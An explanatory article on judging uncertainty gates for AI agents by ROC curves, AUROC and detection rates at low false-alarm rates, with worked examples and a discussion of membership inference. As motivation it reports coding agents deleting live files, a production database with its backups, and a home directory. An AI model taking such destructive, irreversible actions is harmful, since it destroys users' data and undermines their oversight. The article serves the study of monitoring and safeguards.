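# Detection rates at low false-alarm budgets and partial AUROC

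## Uncertainty scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run a command, change a database or send money. Some of these actions cannot be undone. One safeguard is to estimate, before an action runs, how likely the agent is to be wrong about what the action will do, and to hold the action back when the estimate is high. The estimate is called an uncertainty signal, and the rule that holds the action back is called a gate. A gate is judged by how much harm it stops and how much harmless work it interrupts. The standard tool for this is the ROC curve, which dates from radar engineering in the 1940s.

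TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a useful example from September 2026. Its source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details rest on one developer's word. He had given Claude Code, a coding agent, eleven repair jobs on his software, and ten went smoothly. The eleventh involved clearing out an old test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows "junctions", entries that look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case his live files. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 live ones.

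Suppose there is now a gate between the agent and the disk. When the agent proposes the delete command, a separate program computes a signal for it before it runs, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares that with a threshold, say 0.60. Because the signal is above the threshold, the gate pauses the command and asks the developer, who gets a chance to remember the junctions. If the signal had been 0.21, the command would have run.

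*ReDAct* (2026) describes one such gate. A small model reasons about the task and proposes an action, the system scores the small model's uncertainty about that action, and a larger model chooses the action instead if the score is high. Other gates ask the user, block the action or make the agent plan again. Whatever the response, the gate has to compare the score with the threshold before the agent acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, documents agents that refuse only after doing something irreversible.

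### Where the signal comes from

Four kinds of signal are common.

The likelihood of a tool call can be used as an uncertainty score. A language model writes the call in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. It is near zero when the model was almost certain of every token, and each doubtful token raises it. For example, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69. Computing the score requires only the one call that the agent was going to make anyway. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other scores.

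Semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples. The system has the model generate a tool call several times with some randomness, groups the versions that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. If all ten samples delete the same folder, the entropy is 0. If five delete one folder and five delete another, it is 0.69. Without the grouping, calls that list the same arguments in a different order would count as disagreement.

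To get a model's *stated confidence*, one asks it how sure it is, or asks whether the call is correct and takes the probability it gives to the answer "true". This takes little compute but is not obviously reliable. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, on the recorded runs of four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

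*Probes.* A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Researchers train it on activations from past actions that they have labelled right or wrong. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model usually lack.

All four scores are computed from the model, which limits them. Lin and colleagues point out that part of an agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, and introspection on the model cannot estimate that part. The junctions may well have been such a case. If the model had taken them for ordinary folders, all ten samples would have contained the same deletion and the semantic entropy would have been zero.

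### Positives, negatives and the operating point

To grade a signal, one needs to know which actions in a set the gate should have stopped. These are the positives, and for a gate of this kind they are harmful mispredictions, meaning actions whose harmful result the agent failed to foresee. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs) describes a case that fits this definition closely. An agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted a storage volume through the cloud provider's interface. When the founder later asked it to explain, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, the company's test set-up. The call wiped the production database and the backups on the same volume. A model's later account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of what happened inside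 it, but the mistake has the right form, because the agent expected a small consequence and the damage came from one it did not expect.

The negatives are the harmless actions. They include wrong calls that damage nothing, such as a search with a misspelled name, though some studies count every incorrect call as a positive. Deliberately destroying a database falls outside both classes, because the agent predicted the result and there is no reason to expect its uncertainty score to rise.

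Write *s* for the signal and τ for the threshold. The gate raises an alarm when *s* > τ, and two rates describe how it does:

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\tau)=P(s>\tau \mid \text{harmful misprediction}) \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=P(s>\tau \mid \text{harmless action})$$

The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of positives that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives, here harmless actions, that do. Each rate is computed within one class, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. A deployed gate has one threshold and therefore one pair of FPR and TPR, called its operating point. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

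### Ten actions, one threshold at a time

The table lists ten invented actions by an agent that does office and coding chores, ordered from the highest signal to the lowest. Five are harmful mispredictions and five are harmless. The example assumes that somebody later established what each action did or would have done. The last two columns give the rates when the threshold is just below that action's signal, so that the gate stops it and every action above it.

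| Action | Signal | Result | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Delete an old test copy | 0.93 | Harmful: links lead to live files | 0.2 | 0 |
| B. Pay a supplier's invoice | 0.88 | Harmful: the bank details are a fraudster's | 0.4 | 0 |
| C. Archive last year's logs | 0.81 | Harmless | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D. Reset the test database | 0.74 | Harmful: the login points at the real one | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E. Refund a double order | 0.66 | Harmful: the refund had already gone out | 0.8 | 0.2 |
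| F. Move a report to a shared drive | 0.52 | Harmless | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| G. Pay the hosting bill | 0.41 | Harmless | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| H. Install a code library | 0.33 | Harmless | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| I. Delete temporary files | 0.21 | Harmful: a running program needs them | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| J. Rename a draft | 0.08 | Harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the threshold at 1, the gate stops nothing, and both rates are 0. At 0.90 it stops action A, one of the five harmful ones, so the TPR is 0.2 and the FPR is still 0. At 0.85 it also stops B, which raises the TPR to 0.4. At 0.80 it also stops C, which is harmless, so the FPR rises to 0.2 and the TPR doesn't change. At 0.60 it stops A to E, which include four of the five harmful actions and one of the five harmless ones. The agent was nearly certain about the last harmful action, I, so the threshold has to fall past three more harmless actions, F, G and H, to reach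 it.

Plotting each pair with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis, then joining the points, gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which is a staircase here. As the threshold falls, each harmful action it reaches moves the curve up by a fifth, and each harmless one moves it right by a fifth. The curve runs from the strictest threshold at the bottom left, where the gate stops nothing, to the loosest at the top right, where it stops everything. A signal that is pure noise gives a curve close to the diagonal on average, because lowering the threshold then stops additional harmful and harmless actions at the same rate.

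AUROC is the area under this curve. The area under the staircase consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide, one for each step to the right. The strip for C has height 0.4, those for F, G and H have height 0.8, and the one for J has height 1.0. The heights add up to 3.8, so the AUROC is 3.8 × 0.2 = 0.76.

AUROC can also be defined without a curve or threshold, as the chance that a randomly drawn harmful action has a higher signal than a randomly drawn harmless one. Five harmful and five harmless actions make 25 pairs. A and B outscore all five harmless actions, which gives 10 pairs. D and E each outscore four (all but C), which adds 8. I outscores only J, which adds 1. The total is 19 of 25 pairs, or 0.76 again.

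The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Each strip under the curve belongs to one harmless action, and the height of the strip is the share of harmful actions that score above it. Averaging the heights over the harmless actions is therefore the same sum as counting the pairs that the signal ranks correctly. In general,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}\; d\,\mathrm{FPR}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\,P(s^+=s^-)$$

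where *s⁺* is the signal of a random positive and *s⁻* that of a random negative. Noise scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the signals enters, so squaring every number in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.76.

The last term deals with ties, which the ten actions do not have. If a harmful and a harmless action share a score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. Half of the rectangle between the two points lies under the diagonal, so a tied pair counts as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) worked this through on real data in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. A single reader had rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, the reader rated the abnormal scan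 higher in 2,487 and both scans the same in 310. Counting the ties as half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893, which equals the area under the plotted curve with straight lines between its points. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, since a five-point scale loses some of the ranking. A model that states its confidence in a few round numbers would produce ties in the same way.

### Rare harm and costly alarms

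An example with five harmful actions in ten is easy to calculate with but unrealistic, because nobody would keep an agent that did unforeseen damage half the time. Operators deploy an agent after it has got most things right, and even then many of its mistakes do no harm. Reading a file or running a search rarely damages anything, a malformed command fails without running, and many wrong actions are easy to reverse. The few harmful mispredictions that remain look much like the other actions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test that correctly identified the developer's home directory as a dangerous target for deletion. The cleanup step after the test, a routine one for a coding agent, then deleted the directory because it reused the same variable name.

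How rare such actions are depends on the agent and the job, and cannot be determined from news stories. In the junctions case, ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly, but this is little evidence of the usual rate, since the case was reported only because of the eleventh.

Stopping a harmless action wastes time or computation. If the gate asks a person, the agent waits while the person reads the proposed action. An agent left to work overnight may stand idle until morning, and a job that halts halfway may have to start again. If the gate hands over to a larger model, as in *ReDAct*, it uses more computation. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) includes these burdens in the agent's decision. At a decision point, the study copies the environment, tries each permitted move (act, gather evidence, ask or escalate) for one turn, and then lets the same fixed policy continue. It records whether the task succeeded,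 how much interaction it took and whether a critical error occurred. The extra interaction from a needless question can then be compared with the errors that asking might have prevented. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) notes that even a correct alarm can be wasted, because an intervention may not work even when the failure was predicted accurately.

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a week, of which 10 are harmful mispredictions, and the signal performs as in the table. With the threshold at 0.60, the gate catches 8 of the 10 harmful actions but also stops a fifth of the 1,990 harmless ones, which is 398. At two minutes per review, preventing eight accidents takes more than thirteen hours a week. That may be worthwhile if the accidents are wiped databases, but if they are misfiled reports, people may soon switch the gate off. An operator who can spare only one hour a week can review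 about thirty alarms, which allows an FPR of at most 1.5%. On the ten-action curve, this is at the extreme left, well before the first step to the right.

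## What the full AUROC averages over

The usual complaint about AUROC is that it covers the whole ROC curve, while an operator who can do only a few reviews uses only the far left. AUROC is the average detection rate over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Nine tenths of the weight therefore falls on FPRs above 10%, where nobody would run a gate.

The average and its weights follow from arithmetic. The claim that nobody would run a gate above a 10% false-alarm rate depends on costs, and it is too strong. The complaint's conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that detectors with the same AUROC can differ a lot at strict thresholds.

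### Equal weight on every false-positive rate

AUROC integrates the TPR over FPRs from 0 to 1, an interval of length one, so it equals the mean TPR. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) describes it as the average sensitivity (the medical name for TPR) for someone who regards every FPR as equally likely. In the ten-action example, an operator who could not accept an FPR of 0.2 would get a detection rate of 0.4, and the other four strips under the curve would be irrelevant to him.

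Carrington, Manuel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy*, split an example ROC curve with an AUROC of 82% into thirds by FPR. The average sensitivity is 67% in the lowest third, 84% in the middle and 94% in the highest. Even the lowest third extends to an FPR of 33%, which is far too high for most gates.

FPRs below 1% get one hundredth of the weight in the full AUROC. Two detectors can have the same ROC curve above an FPR of 1% even if, at an FPR of 0.5%, one catches 90% of the harm and the other catches none. Their AUROCs would then differ by less than 0.01, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

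Ecologists have made the same complaint about using AUROC to evaluate maps that predict where a species lives. Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008), in *AUC*, advise against AUROC for five reasons, including that it covers parts of the curve where one would rarely operate. They count the extreme left among these parts, because a map drawn with such a strict threshold misses most of the places where the species occurs. A gate with a small false-alarm budget, however, can operate only at the extreme left, even if its detection rate there is poor.

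### What a gate can afford

A decision to stop or allow an action resembles a decision to treat a patient. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, considers a clinician who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. In the simple cases he works through, the best choice depends only on whether the probability of illness is above a single threshold, and the threshold follows from what the patient gains or loses in each outcome. For a gate, write *k* for the cost of stopping a harmless action and *h* for the loss that stopping a harmful one avoids. The gate should stop an action when its probability of being harmful exceeds *k*/(*k* + *h*). If a share π of all actions is harmful, and the ROC curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, this picks out the point where

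$$\text{slope of the ROC curve}=\frac{k}{h}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

To the right of that point, the extra harm that the gate catches is worth less than the extra needless stops.

Detector A is an invented example whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for harmless actions and 1.81 for harmful ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Suppose that a needless stop takes two minutes to review and a harmful misprediction takes 400 minutes to repair. If 10 actions in 2,000 are harmful, as in the earlier example, the best FPR for detector A is 18%. The operator then spends about 12 hours a week on needless reviews and saves about 54 hours of repairs. If 1 action in 2,000 is harmful, the best FPR is 1.5%. If 1 in 20,000 is harmful, it is 0.03%.

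So the claim that nobody would run a gate above 10% is right when harm is rare but wrong when harm is both frequent and expensive to repair. It is also weaker when stops are easy to handle, as they may be when a larger model reviews the alarms instead of a person. But the 18% figure assumes that the reviewer reads the three-hundredth alarm of the week as carefully as the third, and that the operator has twelve hours a week for review. An operator with one hour a week has to stay near 1.5%, whatever the repairs cost.

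### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.90

Real ROC curves often cross, so the detector with the higher AUROC can have the lower TPR at strict thresholds. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues, who tried a variety of classifiers on ten datasets and found that a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of them. AUROC would rank detectors correctly at strict thresholds if they were all like A, with normal scores of equal spread, and differed only in the distance between the two means. AUROC would then determine the whole curve, and a higher value would mean a higher TPR at every FPR.

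Two more invented detectors show how far apart curves with the same area can be. Harmless scores are again normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector B gives harmful actions scores with mean 1.43 and standard deviation 0.5, so they are bunched together a little above the typical harmless score. Detector C gives them scores with mean 2.87 and standard deviation 2, so many are extreme and some are lower than the average harmless score. For a harmful mean μ and standard deviation σ,

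$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)\qquad \mathrm{TPR}(f)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-z_f}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and *z*<sub>f</sub> is the score that a share *f* of harmless actions exceed. For an FPR of 1%, *z*<sub>f</sub> is 2.33. The first formula gives 0.90 for all three detectors. The second gives these detection rates:

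| Detector | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 5% FPR | 10% FPR | 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (equal spread) | 10% | 30% | 57% | 70% | 96% |
| B (narrow) | 0.04% | 4% | 33% | 62% | 99.8% |
| C (wide) | 46% | 61% | 73% | 79% | 92% |

In a week with 10 harmful actions and 1,990 harmless ones, each of these gates would raise about twenty false alarms at an FPR of 1%. The operator would catch about six of the ten harmful actions with C, about three with A, and usually none with B. At an FPR of 0.1%, B would catch fewer harmful actions than a gate that stops actions at random, which would catch 0.1% of them.

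C has the highest detection rate of the three at every FPR below 17%, and B has the highest at every FPR above it. These differences cancel out in the average because B's lead of a few points over a long range of FPRs offsets C's lead over a short one, which is 57 points at 1% FPR. When the gate stops half of the harmless actions, B catches nearly every harmful one, while C still misses 8%.

### What a given AUROC guarantees

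The normal distributions are only a convenience, and the more general question is how low the detection rate can be for a given AUROC. An ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises. If the TPR is *y* at FPR *f*, the curve to the left of *f* is no higher than *y*, so the area there is at most *fy*. To the right the curve is no higher than 1, so the area there is at most 1 − *f*. Adding the two and solving for *y* gives a floor:

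$$\mathrm{TPR}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-1+f}{f}$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With an AUROC of 0.90 this guarantees nothing until the FPR passes 10%. With 0.99 it guarantees nothing until the FPR passes 1%. To see how that can happen, suppose there are 1,000 harmless actions, and that ten of them score higher than every harmful action while the other 990 score lower than every harmful action. Each harmful action beats 990 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.99. The gate has to raise ten false alarms before it catches anything, and an operator who could accept only nine would catch nothing at all.

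A curve like that is strange, since the highest scores belong only to harmless actions. It is reasonable to hope that a higher score always means a higher probability of harm. The ROC curve is then concave, which means that its slope never increases from left to right. (Hand follows the custom in machine learning and calls such curves convex.) A concave curve cannot rise above its tangent at any point. If it passes through (*f*, *y*), it therefore has the most area when it follows the tangent there up to the top of the plot and then runs flat. The area above it is a triangle in the top left corner. As long as *y* is below one half, that triangle is smallest when the tangent passes through the origin, and it then has height 1 and base *f*/*y*. So 1 − AUROC is at least *f*/(2*y*), and

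$$\mathrm{TPR}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{f}{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}$$

This holds while the right-hand side is below one half. At larger FPRs, the same argument with a flatter tangent gives a floor of 1 − (1 − AUROC)/(2*f*).

| AUROC | Curve | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 5% FPR | 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | concave | 0.5% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | any | 0 | 0 | 80% | 90% |
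| 0.99 | concave | 5% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.999 | any | 0 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.999 | concave | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |

As a rule of thumb, AUROC guarantees a detection rate above zero only when the FPR exceeds about 1 − AUROC. An operator who needs a guarantee at 1% FPR should want an AUROC well above 0.99.

A concave curve also has a maximum TPR at each FPR. If the curve passes through (*f*, *y*), it lies on or above the straight lines that join (0, 0), (*f*, *y*) and (1, 1). The area under those lines is (1 + *y* − *f*)/2, so the TPR at *f* is at most 2 × AUROC − 1 + *f*. If a paper gives only an AUROC of 0.90, and the curve is concave, the detection rate at an FPR of 1% could be anywhere from 5% to 81%.

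Detector B's TPR of 3.7% at an FPR of 1% is below the concave floor of 5%. Its curve is not concave at the strict end, because its harmful scores are so tightly bunched that the highest scores are mostly harmless ones. Hand points out that whenever a curve falls below the straight line between two of its points, an operator can reach any point on the line by choosing at random between the two thresholds. For B, the operator would use a threshold with an FPR of about 5.7% and act on roughly one alarm in six, picked at random. The FPR is then 1% and the TPR is 6.7%. That nearly doubles the detection rate, but it would be hard to explain to the owner of a deleted database that the gate raised an alarm and the operator ignored it because of a random draw.

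### Hand's objection and the replies to it

AUROC averages over the wrong FPRs, but Hand's main objection to it is about costs. For any fixed ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, one threshold gives the smallest loss. An evaluator who does not know the ratio can assign probabilities to the possible ratios and average the smallest loss for each, weighted by those probabilities. Hand proved that for concave curves one such average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC), so ranking detectors by AUROC is the same as ranking them by this loss. But the probabilities that make the equation true come from the distribution of the detector's own scores, so they differ for every detector.

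Each cost ratio corresponds to one probability of harm, *k*/(*k* + *h*), above which the gate should stop actions. AUROC weights each of these probabilities by how many actions the detector puts at that level. The more often a detector puts the probability of harm near one half, the more weight AUROC gives to the case where a miss and a false alarm cost the same. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. He constructs two curves that both have an AUROC of 0.75. The implied probability that the two errors are equally serious is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other.

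Suppose his formula is applied to A, B and C on a test set with as many harmful actions as harmless ones. Most operators of a gate would care about the cost ratios at which a miss is at least ten times as bad as a needless stop. Those ratios get 19% of the weight in A's average, 29% in B's and none in C's, yet all three have an AUROC of 0.90.

Hand's remedy is the H measure, which uses one fixed distribution of cost ratios for every detector. The default distribution peaks at equal costs, and he recommends that anyone who knows more about the costs use their own distribution and report the default result as well. H is 0 for a detector that cannot separate the classes and 1 for a perfect one. On a small set of bank customers, one classifier had a higher AUROC than another (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both classifiers were close to useless, so the example shows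 only that the two measures can disagree. H also depends on how common positives are. With 10 harmful actions in 2,000, about 97% of the default weight falls on cost ratios for which detector A's best threshold has an FPR below 0.5%. H then measures performance at strict thresholds, but only if the test set has the same share of harmful actions as the real work.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on his assumption that the user always picks the best threshold. They think this is optimistic, since users may not know how to find that threshold, and it may change from one dataset to the next. They assume instead that the user takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, and that every balance between the two errors, given their costs and how common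 each class is, is equally likely. The expected loss is then (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4, which depends on the detector only through its AUROC, so the incoherence disappears. They also show that H is a variant of the area under the cost curve, a measure Drummond and Holte had introduced earlier, and they regard Hand's hump-shaped distribution as no less arbitrary than a flat one.

The mathematics is right, but it applies to a user who sets the threshold by copying the score of a randomly chosen action. Real operators set thresholds imperfectly, but not this way. Even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 1/4 in this scheme because the threshold is random. Someone who set a gate by picking one of last week's 2,000 actions at random and copying its score would, on average, stop about half of all harmless actions.

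Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, accepted part of the reply. They distinguish two ways of using a score. If the user stops every case whose probability of harm is above some fixed level, AUROC remains incoherent, and they show this without mentioning costs. If the user has limited resources and flags a fixed share of cases, as in medical screening or fraud detection, the threshold can reasonably differ between detectors, and AUROC is coherent. Using it then amounts to assuming that one is as likely to flag nearly everybody as hardly anybody, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.

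Many uses of a gate fall under their screening case, because the operator can do only a fixed number of reviews. Hand's charge of incoherence has little force there, so the dispute about it can be left open. The simpler objection to equal weights still stands, since neither side gives a reason why a gate should be as likely to run at an FPR of 90% as at 1%. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later recommended choosing the measure according to what the user knows about the conditions of use and how he will set the threshold. An operator who knows he has one hour a week for reviews already has much of the information needed for that choice.

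### Where AUROC is still the right number

AUROC requires no choice of budget. Hand counts this among its merits, because two researchers with the same scores will report the same number. This is useful when a signal is new and nobody knows where it will run, or when many operators with different budgets will use it. It is most useful when one detector's curve is above another's everywhere, since AUROC then ranks them correctly for every budget. But weighting all FPRs equally is also a choice, and once an operator can say even roughly that he will not go above 5%, AUROC ignores that limit. Partial AUROC, the area over a chosen range of FPR, is one way to take it into account.

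Dropping a signal because its AUROC is low can also be a mistake. Suppose a signal gives very high scores to 30% of harmful actions and to no harmless ones, and scores all other actions at random. Its AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, well below detector B's 0.90. But at an FPR of 1% it catches about 31% of harmful actions, roughly eight times as many as B.

Another defence of AUROC is that it does not depend on how common positives are. A researcher can test a signal on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions and expect the same AUROC in a deployment where one action in a thousand is harmful. Accuracy and the share of alarms that are genuine would both change, but TPR at a fixed FPR would not, so this is no reason to prefer AUROC to TPR at a fixed FPR. The defence also holds only if the harmless actions in the test are of the same kind as those in the deployment. Lobo and colleagues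 regard the effect of the choice of negatives as the most serious problem with AUROC in their field, where researchers can raise the AUROC of a species map by extending it to places where the species obviously could not live.

Lobo and colleagues' point also applies to agents. Adding fifteen harmless file reads, all with scores below 0.05, to the ten-action example gives 100 pairs of a harmful and a harmless action. The signal ranks 94 of them correctly, so the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.94, even though the signal is no better at telling a dangerous deletion from a safe one. Fixing the FPR does not remove the problem, because the single false alarm on action C now counts as an FPR of 5% instead of 20%. It is therefore hard to compare AUROCs, or detection rates at the same FPR, across benchmarks unless their harmless actions are similar.

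The last argument for AUROC is that it varies less in small samples. It uses every pair of a harmful and a harmless action, whereas a threshold at 1% FPR depends on the few harmless actions with the highest scores. With 100 harmless actions, it depends on one or two. AUROC is therefore a sensible way to check whether a signal carries any information when data is limited, or to choose between versions of one signal whose ROC curves have similar shapes. If the shapes differ, a precise AUROC is of little use. Even if a very large test set confirmed that detectors B and C both have an AUROC of 0.90, an operator with a 1% false-alarm budget would still not know from that number which of them catches 4% of the harm and which catches 61%.

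## True-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate

An operator who can accept false alarms on 1% of harmless actions wants to know how much harm a detector catches at that rate, and the simplest course is to measure exactly that. The TPR at x% FPR is the detection rate when the threshold is as low as it can go without stopping more than x% of harmless actions:

$$\mathrm{TPR@}x=\mathrm{TPR}(\tau_x),\qquad \tau_x=\min\{\tau:\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)\le x\}$$

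On a test set with *n* harmless actions, the procedure has four steps.

1. Sort the harmless scores from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply *n* by x% and round down. The result, *k*, is the number of false alarms allowed.
3. Use the harmless score in place *k* + 1 as the threshold. An alarm needs a score strictly above the threshold, so at most *k* harmless actions raise one.
4. Count the harmful actions that score above the threshold and divide by the number of harmful actions.

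With the fifteen harmless file reads added, the ten-action example has five harmful actions and twenty harmless ones. An FPR of 5% allows one false alarm. The second-highest harmless score is 0.52, and four of the five harmful actions score above it, so the TPR at 5% FPR is 80%. An FPR of 1% allows a fifth of a false alarm, which rounds down to none. The threshold is then the highest harmless score, 0.81, and the TPR is 40%. With twenty harmless actions, the FPR can only move in steps of 5 percentage points, so this "TPR at 1% FPR" is the TPR at 0%. Measuring at 1% takes at least 100 harmless actions, and at 0.1% at least 1,000.

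### Tied scores

Ties complicate the third step. Suppose the budget allows ten false alarms on 1,000 harmless actions, four of which score above 0.95 and another twelve exactly 0.95. The threshold is the eleventh-highest score, 0.95. The gate then raises four false alarms instead of ten, and a harmful action that also scores 0.95 counts as missed. Any lower threshold would stop all twelve tied actions and raise the FPR to at least 1.6%. Some evaluators draw a straight line between the two neighbouring points of the ROC curve and read off the TPR at exactly 1%. That figure is higher, but an operator could reach it only by stopping half of the tied actions at random.

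Signals with few distinct values often have no threshold that gives the target FPR. Ten samples can fall into groups in only 42 ways, so their semantic entropy takes at most 42 values. The highest, 2.30, means that all ten samples differ. If that happens for 3% of harmless actions, stopping only actions above 2.30 stops nothing, and any lower threshold stops at least 3% of harmless actions. The TPR at 1% FPR is then zero, however many harmful actions also reach 2.30. A confidence that the model states in multiples of ten per cent is coarser still. More samples would help, and so would a second signal that breaks ties, such as the likelihood of the tool call. Because a zero at 1% FPR can come from the coarse scale rather than a lack of information, it helps to check which FPRs the signal can produce.

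### The best rule under a cap on false alarms

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated hypothesis testing in the same way: cap the rate of false alarms, then look for the test that detects the most. Their lemma identifies the winner. Among all rules with a given FPR, the one with the highest TPR stops the cases with the highest likelihood ratio, which for a gate is

$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{harmful})}{p(s\mid\text{harmless})}$$

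Stopping every action with score *s* adds p(s | harmless) to the false-positive rate and p(s | harmful) to the true-positive rate, so Λ is the true-positive rate gained per unit of false-positive rate. The best rule stops actions with the highest Λ first and continues until the false-positive rate reaches the cap. Any other rule replaces some of these actions with ones that have a lower Λ, so it detects less.

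A threshold on the score is therefore the best rule only if Λ rises with the score. For detector B, Λ does not always rise, and a rule that stopped only actions scoring between 1.83 and 1.98 would catch about 8% of harmful actions at 1% FPR, compared with 4% for a threshold.

The operator doesn't have to assign a cost to either kind of error, unlike in the cost calculation for detector A. But choosing the cap still requires weighing those costs. If they justify a cap of 18% and the operator sets it at 1%, the rule will be the best one available at 1%, but the cap will be too strict.

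### Membership inference

Work on privacy did much to interest machine-learning researchers in this measure. A membership inference attack takes a trained model and a record, such as a patient's file, and predicts whether the record was in the training data. Researchers had mostly evaluated these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% or lower.

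Their argument starts from two imaginary attacks. Attack A determines membership with certainty for 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right about each user with probability 50.05%. On equal numbers of members and non-members, both have an accuracy of 50.05%, although B is practically useless and A exposes some people completely.

AUROC doesn't separate A and B either. If A gives the members it recognises the highest score and everyone else a random score, its AUROC is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. B outputs only yes or no, with a TPR of 50.05% and an FPR of 49.95%. Joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines also gives an area of 0.5005. But at an FPR of 0.001%, A finds 0.101% of members. B would find only 0.001%, because it would have to choose randomly among its yeses to get the FPR that low.

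A real attack turned out to have a similar flaw. It flags the records on which the model's error, or loss, is smallest, because training reduces the loss on training data. Carlini and colleagues ran it against an image classifier that they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attack was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. None of the 1% with the highest loss were members. So the attack is good at ruling out membership, but it identifies no members at an FPR of 0.1% and does no better than chance below an FPR of 20%.

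They then tested earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 alongside their own. The attack of Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about the images least like the others. Sablayrolles and colleagues adjust the threshold for each image according to how hard it is to classify.

| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
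| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The newer attack, LiRA (the Likelihood Ratio Attack), tries to apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The attacker trains 256 "shadow" models, half with the image in the training data and half without it. For each group, he fits a normal distribution to the models' confidence in the correct label, after a transformation that makes it roughly normal. He then finds the density of the attacked model's confidence under each distribution, and the ratio of the two densities is the score. LiRA therefore judges each image against the shadow models' confidence on that same image, whereas the loss threshold treats every image alike. This helps because some images are easy to classify whether or not the model has trained on them.

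More recent work has also found that attacks can rank differently by AUROC than by TPR at a low FPR. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found that using a single threshold for all images gave an AUROC of 60.0% on CIFAR-10, against 55.6% for a lower-compute version of LiRA that uses only the models trained without the image. At an FPR of 0.1%, the single threshold found 0.1% of members and the lower-compute LiRA found 3.3%.

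It is less clear how far this carries over to gates. Attack A counts as a success because exposing even a few people is a breach of privacy. A gate that reliably identified 0.1% of harmful actions and did no better than chance on the rest would, at a low FPR, let nearly all harmful actions through. Gates need a low FPR because harmful actions are rare and reviews take effort, but these reasons seldom justify a limit as strict as 0.001%. A monitor for deliberate misconduct by a model is closer to the privacy case, since one confirmed catch may be enough reason to withdraw the model.

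### Log-log ROC plots

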